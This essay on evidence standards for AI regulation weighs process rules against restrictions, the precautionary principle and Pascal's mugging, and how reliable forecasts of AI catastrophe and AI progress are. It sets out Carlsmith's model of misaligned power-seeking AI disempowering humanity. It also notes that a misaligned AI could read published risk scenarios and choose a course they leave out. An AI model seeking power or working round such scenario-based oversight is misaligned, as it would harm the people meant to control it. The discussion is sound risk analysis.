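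Harms without a precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the related point that a disaster can be predictable even if it has never happened before.

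Casper and colleagues are also concerned about who does the research. They cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to technical performance far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles. They also cite a study in which a large majority of the academic computer scientists covered had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them.

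*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives more reassuring evidence about industry influence. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information related to AI, and found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if they were swamping regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not cover private lobbying, and it could not count research that companies never published.

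These biases make an absence of bad results less reassuring, but they do not show that the hidden results are bad. The natural response is to collect a less biased sample.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to do this by law, and distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules generate the missing information.

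The distinction bears on one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it selected models by size and cost. Casper and colleagues agree that cost and computing power are poor proxies for danger, and that a government would need a careful cost-benefit analysis before using them to forbid anything. But if developers only have to register systems above a threshold, a badly chosen threshold means that some companies register systems unnecessarily.

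They list 15 goals, all of them process rules that do not presuppose any particular risk.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government | An institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems |
| Knowing what exists | Registration of the most advanced systems; basic facts about each system and its intended behaviour; records of the computing power developers use |
| Assessing and managing risks | Developers' own risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; shutdown procedures |
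| Learning from use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Making the records matter | Access to the documents for officials and, in redacted form, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United Kingdom only the first. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

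Documentation needs to be compulsory because the law otherwise gives companies a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, since an engineer's worried email can lose them a case years later. A company that investigates a risk thoroughly may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. If every developer has to keep such records and a court can compare them, a careless company will have to explain why it investigated less than the others.

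Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that 15 requirements would be a burden. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. The second is that reporting rules would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it is consuming.

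The second reply depends on lawmakers responding sensibly to what they learn. Matthew Barnett, who expects society to regulate technology too heavily, doubts that they will. He argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that pushing for more AI regulation will probably carry it further past the best level. If the $10 million reporting rule had a 1% chance of leading to a useless $100 billion restriction, its expected cost would rise to about $1 billion. Under the action rule, the probability needed to justify it would then rise from 0.1% to about 10%. But good reports could also prevent a useless restriction by showing that a feared ability does not exist. Neither side offers much evidence on the political question of whether reporting rules lead to better or worse laws.

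### A high standard for policies that are hard to reverse

In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University seemed to take the opposite side. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions in society.

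Casper and colleagues found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. Somebody could argue that existing reports had already met them, or that nothing ever would, and an opponent of regulation could exploit that uncertainty indefinitely. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A notice later added to the article said that some authors had other affiliations, without specifying which. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make it wrong to require a high standard of evidence for highly committal policies.

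In July 2025, all seventeen and three further colleagues made more specific proposals and listed several of their outside interests. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. Much of this overlaps with the 15 goals. They also recommended "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides in advance which evidence will trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will appear next year or in thirty years can still agree now on how to respond to it.

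Some researchers who want a high standard of evidence would accept more than laboratory proof. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including theory and simulations. Bommasani thinks AI policy lacks a process for experts to reach agreement, like the one climate scientists have. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to provide it, and acknowledges that the conference's ties to the AI industry would need careful handling.

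The three colleagues who joined Bommasani in July 2025 had just worked with him on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. The report notes that medicine can often insist on randomised trials, but that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that. It therefore accepts several other kinds of systematic analysis as evidence, including modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparisons with past cases. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

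That example supports admitting theory as evidence, but it makes the theories available for AI look stronger than they are. Physicists can predict an explosion because experiments have confirmed the underlying physics many times. No comparably tested theory predicts whether a future AI system will seek power. A model of that question may be worth considering and still have a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

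The writers are more careful about what to do with such evidence. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, as Casado did, but do not share Casado's conclusion that regulation should wait until researchers understand that risk. Because the evidence is inconclusive, they favour policies that generate more: public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

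### How far the camps agree

Casper and colleagues would accept weak evidence as a reason to delay a ban, and Bommasani's group would not accept it as a reason to delay a disclosure rule. Even *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* sets a lower standard of evidence for cheap preparations than for drastic action. Casper and members of Bommasani's group also worked on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan, who signed both of the Bommasani group's articles, was one of its senior advisers.

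The remaining dispute is mostly about how to classify particular policies. A researcher sees a requirement for outside audits as a process rule, but a small company that cannot release its model until the auditor has finished may see it as a licence. A reporting threshold is easy to change on paper, but firms may have organised themselves around it. The camps also disagree about how much to infer from a company's silence and who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

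California's legislature chose some of the less burdensome measures. SB 53, the law that followed the report in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It does not require them to get approval before releasing a model or to undergo independent audits. New York passed a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, later that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

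People with very different estimates of the risk can accept these laws as a compromise. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and close will still find them inadequate, because reports help only if somebody acts on them in time.

### The precautionary principle

Under the action rule, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) considers this point obvious but widely neglected in public debate about AI. If the loss in the earlier example were $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the probability needed to justify the restriction would fall from 20% to 0.2%.

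Supporters of precaution often invoke the precautionary principle. The action rule already implies its mild form, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone sensible measures against a serious danger. The strong form goes further and forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, takes a position closer to the strong form in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that because the stakes are so high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He says that many of the reassuring arguments he has heard are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning, and that nobody has a method that would guarantee control of an AI more capable than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the burden of proof on those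 who want restrictions.

The strong form is hard to apply when there are dangers on both sides. Slower AI development might delay a cure for cancer, so nobody can prove that a restriction is safe either. Bengio accepts that a decision has to weigh both dangers, and thinks it may be worth finding the cure a bit later to avoid the chance of everyone dying. This is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, with the lives lost to delay counted in C. It can justify a great deal of caution, but only after someone has estimated how much the caution would help and what would be given up for it.

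The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to argue for caution with as few assumptions as possible. He reasons that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligent AI, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, so any reasonable estimate gives it at least a 1% chance of arriving within that time. If humanity might not survive the technology, that is enough to make it a credible near-term risk that deserves urgent investigation and some investment in precautions.

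One critic replied that the chance for any given decade is far below 1% unless specific evidence raises it, and that early progress is a poor guide. Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea were already discussing whether Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could think intelligently in the 1840s, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. Defenders of the argument answered that the rate for an arbitrary decade doesn't apply to one in which progress is extraordinary and leading experts are worried. One defender started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. This defender cut the 2.5% to a fifth for the coming decade, and thought the remaining 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

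Chappell's argument supports less than it may seem to, because a 1% chance of building a technology that humanity *might* not survive means a less than 1% chance of that technology causing a catastrophe. If the technology had a 10% chance of causing one, the overall probability would be 0.1%. With a loss of $1 trillion, that is just high enough for the reporting rule to break even, but the restriction would need a probability 200 times higher. It may be enough to justify investigation and modest precautions, which are all Chappell asks for.

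The critic also argued that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that does not exist. In the action rule, this means that s is close to zero, and if that were true, no probability of catastrophe would justify the spending. Researchers can now experiment on AI agents, so it is hard to argue that all safety work is useless, though particular projects may well achieve nothing.

### When the stakes can justify anything

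If a rule multiplies probability by loss, the probability needed to justify a measure shrinks towards zero as the loss, L, grows. This is a weakness, because an advocate can then defend any policy by describing a large enough disaster. The creationist's version of Pascal's wager raised the same problem.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) examines the problem in a dialogue. A stranger in an alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the man is honest is one in ten quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 days. He values his wallet at one day, so he hands it over.

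His friend Arnauld suggests allowing for mistakes in such tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers just enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger promises 10,000 times as many days, and the offer is really worth about 7,500, so he should accept. Pascal should therefore accept only when he thinks the mugger is less likely to be honest.

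Allowing for error can therefore protect Pascal from some bad deals, but a large enough promise can overcome any finite discount. Russell also applies the correction to charity, where donors may need to shrink their estimates for a speculative project even though nobody is trying to cheat them.

Bengio replies that AI risk is a different kind of case. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm, which is many orders of magnitude above the mugger's odds. The argument also doesn't depend on infinite losses, since AI could do unacceptable damage well short of extinction. The reply succeeds if something like 5% is a reasonable estimate. For anyone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion, multiplying that figure by the value of all future generations repeats the mugger's reasoning.

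At such low probabilities, people also can't tell whether a measure would raise or lower the overall risk. A restriction on AI might prevent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, or it might delay an invention that would have prevented a different one. Without evidence that one effect is larger, even the sign of s is unknown, and multiplying s by an enormous loss gives an enormous number that could be positive or negative. When the risk is several per cent and there is a proposed mechanism, people can at least look for evidence about which effect is larger.

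A practical safeguard is to fix the size of the loss before arguing about its probability, using a deliberately modest figure such as the cost of a severe pandemic. This figure will understate the loss from extinction, so a measure that is justified at that level does not depend on astronomical stakes. With a loss of $1 trillion, the reporting rule is justified if the risk is above 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.02% can justify the $100 billion restriction only by raising the loss to more than $1,000 trillion, which makes the case depend mostly on the assumed size of the disaster.

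## What a probability estimate of AI catastrophe is worth

The rule for when to act requires a probability, and nobody can get one for AI catastrophe by counting past cases. The available estimates come from people's judgement, sometimes combined with a calculation, and they differ enough to support almost any policy. Critics think the numbers only make guesses look precise. Defenders reply that people who refuse to give numbers still act on guesses, and that others can't check those guesses unless they are stated.

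### Six judgements multiplied together

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that misaligned power-seeking by AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and would make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

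| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
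| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit the premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which of the six judgements changed.

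Carlsmith acknowledges in the report that the figure is unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also go wrong more systematically. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal suggests that Silver neglected the connection between the stages. A candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances of surviving the later ones should rise.

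Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine having actually learned that the earlier premises are true. People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, in which case every extra step lowers the total. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

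### How the choice of average changes the answer

An essay entered in a 2022 contest on AI risk argued that calculations like this one overstate the danger. Its author asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for their probabilities on a similar series of steps. A computer then picked one person's answer for each step, often mixing answers from different people, and multiplied them together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

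That figure is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it for two results means converting both to odds, multiplying them, taking the square root and converting the answer back to a probability. The simple mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

The two averages differ so much because very low results strongly affect the geometric mean. If one result is 0.1% and the other is 50%, the simple mean is about 25%. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 32, or 3%. A single result of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the essay's author had to change answers of 0% to 1% before converting them to odds.

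The right average depends on what the numbers represent. If half of 2,000 worlds had a 0.1% risk and the other half had a 50% risk, about 501 would suffer a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should therefore act on the simple mean, a probability of about 25%. The geometric mean is better for combining the opinions of several people who have considered the same question. One commenter on the essay reported that it had outperformed the simple mean in two large comparisons of this kind.

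The essay describes its 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, so their simple mean, 9.6%, is a better probability to act on than the other average, 1.6%. The author thought either average was defensible and mainly wanted readers to look at the whole spread of results.

Mixing answers from different people also lowered the estimate. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% for each of six steps, which multiplies to one in a million, and another who gives 99% for each, which multiplies to 94%. The simple mean of their totals is 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from one of the two people, the mean falls to about 2.6%, because nearly every draw includes some of the first person's low answers. The survey's respondents were less consistently optimistic or pessimistic than these two, so mixing had a smaller effect on their estimate.

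| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The survey also assumed that someone will build advanced AI, whereas Carlsmith gave this a 65% chance by 2070. On the same assumption, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes about 8%, close to the survey's simple mean of 9.6%. The two questions still differ in other ways, such as the deadline, but the 1.6% is hardly evidence that the respondents were less worried than Carlsmith.

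The essay's most useful result may be where its respondents disagreed. The fourteen who considered themselves at least marginally expert put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates, so research on containment could do more to settle their disagreement than research on the other steps.

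### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Both calculations assume that their list of steps is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for mistakes of this kind, in a paper about risks that experts had calculated to be extremely small:

probability of catastrophe = (chance the calculation is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

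For example, a calculation might put the risk from a physics experiment at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the calculated risk. Checking the calculation again would reassure people more than refining its answer from one in a billion to one in two billion.

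The same formula lowers high estimates. If a model of AI risk gives 50%, but there is a 40% chance that the model is flawed and the risk would then be only 1%, the total is about 30%. This correction is much smaller than the one for a tiny estimate, which a slight chance of error can multiply by a thousand. Reducing a 50% risk by the same factor would require being at least 99.9% sure that the model is wrong.

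titotal describes a calculation that badly needs such a correction. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how rare such attacks were. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three powers of ten, and the extension covers another seven. titotal points out that a slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times lower. That would reduce the risk by less than 3 in a billion, whereas an upward bend, perhaps because of a new weapon, could add far more than that.

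In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their models. They add that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. The one-in-a-million answer above depends almost entirely on two guesses. But someone who reports the original one in a billion is also guessing, because that figure treats the chance of a mistake as zero.

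### What happened when forecasters argued for months

If judgement is unavoidable, informed people might at least correct each other's mistakes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave them the chance. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in subjects related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants were paid to persuade one another as well as to forecast. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

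| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament's organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was too little evidence to move anyone from their initial beliefs. A later analysis suggests that some participants were also seeking to confirm what they already thought. People who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where events would soon have proved them wrong.

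The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than who answers it. titotal quotes the tournament report on a separate survey of college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction caused by AI was 2% when they answered with a percentage. In a follow-up, the same group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have led people to give tiny numbers, or the percentage format may have led them to give large ones, but in either case the answers are very weak evidence about the risk from AI.

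Modesty can inflate an estimate too. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance only because they feel unable to rule it out may be making the same mistake. This criticism doesn't apply to someone with specific reasons to think a catastrophe might happen.

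Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most people who attend such a meeting are already worried about AI, and the estimate covers a broader outcome than extinction alone.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, that asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the same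 experts put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 15%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 3% from 2022, which was for extinction, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely.

The forecast is more useful than a single number because it gives separate probabilities for slower and faster AI progress. By 2030, people will know which description of progress was closer to the truth, and anyone who accepts the experts' figures already knows how much the answer should change their estimate.

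### Whether a track record can show whom to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to arrive at a probability, and they think two of them, past cases and theory, fail for AI. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some forecasters use theory to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate would not show whether people will be able to control it.

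That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor sketch a proof that a forecaster's track record is a poor test for rare events. Two forecasters predict two separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%.

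A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the average difference in score is tiny. Over all events, the average difference is around 0.01², or one in ten thousand. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would have the better score. Under the Brier score, which is based on the square of the error, it would take about a trillion.

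These huge numbers depend on the design of the test. If both forecasters predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. If all of those events have true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. A forecaster who gives 1% to 300 independent events, each with a true chance of one in a million, will almost certainly see none of them happen. If 1% were the right probability, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. So we can detect someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, though hardly anyone has a long enough record on rare events.

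Even a perfect record of this kind might not carry over to AI, because a person who is good at estimating the chance of a bank failure or a dam collapse may have no special insight into superintelligence. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's first short-run questions and how high they put the long-term risks. People therefore can't yet use the tournament to decide whether the 3% or the 0.38% deserves more trust.

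Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. More precisely, as they explain in a note, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of that range, which a few high possibilities can pull well above the median. But the mean is the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, as the example of the 2,000 worlds showed. It would exaggerate the risk only if readers took it for the most likely value.

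### What people can do with an uncertain number

A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor by defending numerical estimates, mainly as a way to communicate. Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, as a survey of 23 NATO officers found. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk negligible or say that restrictions would increase it, readers cannot tell how large a risk or increase they mean.

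Numbers can be misread as well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a techno-optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. They describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Still, because Khan gave a figure, other people could notice how differently she was using the word "techno-optimist".

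The reply gives an example in which one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. By stating numbers in advance, both people show which events would change their minds.

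But the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Either that estimate was too low or the planned revision is too large. This is a good argument for the reply's conclusion, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

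Forecasts of a single event can also follow the evidence better than commentary does. On 15 December 2021, four days after Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, its users put the chance at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. But those forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and knew they would soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have less evidence to observe, and some of them may never learn whether they were right.

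A very uncertain estimate can still settle a decision. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the hypothetical reporting rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.1%, and the restriction on AI development is worth its cost when the risk is above 20%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% and the tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% all fall between these thresholds, so they justify the rule but not the restriction. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the threshold for the restriction falls to 0.2%, and all of these estimates exceed it. In this example, people would gain more from agreeing on the size of the loss, and on whether the measures would work, than from narrowing down the probability.

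Forecasts of AI risk usually include the precautions that the forecaster expects, so a low estimate is not in itself a reason to drop those precautions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of extinction from an asteroid is lower if people are likely to deflect it, but that this is no reason to cancel the deflection. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because smaller failures would probably prompt a response. A government that did nothing because of the 5% estimate would make that response less likely. Officials need one estimate with a policy and another without it, but few forecasters provide both.

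### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

All of these methods start from a catastrophe that someone has already described. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about catastrophes nobody has thought of. In medicine, regulators usually know what harm to look for, such as liver damage, and need to find out how often a drug causes it. For advanced AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete, so adding up the listed risks will give too low a total.

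Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. It gives insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated cycle:

1. One team writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
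2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. They publish the scenario and the new total, and the first team writes another scenario.

An incomplete list of disasters can make an estimate of expected losses too low. Suppose a disaster happens once in 1,000 years and costs $500 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If an analyst who never wrote scenarios had only a 20% chance of thinking of it, they would underestimate the total by $400 million a year on average.

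Separating the two groups is meant to keep a vivid story from leading to a high probability estimate. A writer can describe the end of the world in convincing detail, and an underwriter who had no part in writing the scenario can still judge that it will almost certainly never happen. This answers part of the complaint in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* that scenarios persuade people without being evidence. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could interrupt the chain of events, which may be useful even if the scenario's probability is unknown.

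The separation works only if the underwriters are less easily alarmed than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters overreact too, the process could persuade a regulator to ban something harmless, and an analyst who had never heard the story might do better. Their main model assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average to zero. That assumption may be reasonable for car bombs, but the surveys on extinction suggest that many people can be wrong in the same direction.

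The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because insurers mainly estimate the size of the losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they insure near the imagined explosion. Under the AI proposal they would also have to estimate a probability, and for a catastrophe without precedent they would have to rely on the same kind of judgement as Carlsmith and the tournament's forecasters. A detailed scenario makes the probability harder to estimate, because a bombing on one particular street corner is extremely improbable, and underwriters have to price all the similar attacks it represents.

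Carpenter and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system could read the published scenarios and choose a course of action they don't include. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

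## How forecasts and controlled studies of AI progress have turned out

Since 2022, people have used expert judgement, home-made models, scenarios and experiments to estimate what AI systems would be able to do by a certain date. Many of those dates have passed, so we can now score those estimates, though we can't yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe. Most of the forecasters expected too little progress, and a few expected too much. The most careful experiment of the period produced a sound result, but developers soon stopped using the tools it tested.

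### The tournament's questions about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
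|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. The last column works like a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true figure is much lower.

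Experts also expected more change than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend algorithm.

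Later forecasts of AI progress have also turned out too low. In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% for the first year. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the forecast.

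### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress now start from METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times. The agent usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the professionals took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, found the same way, is shorter.

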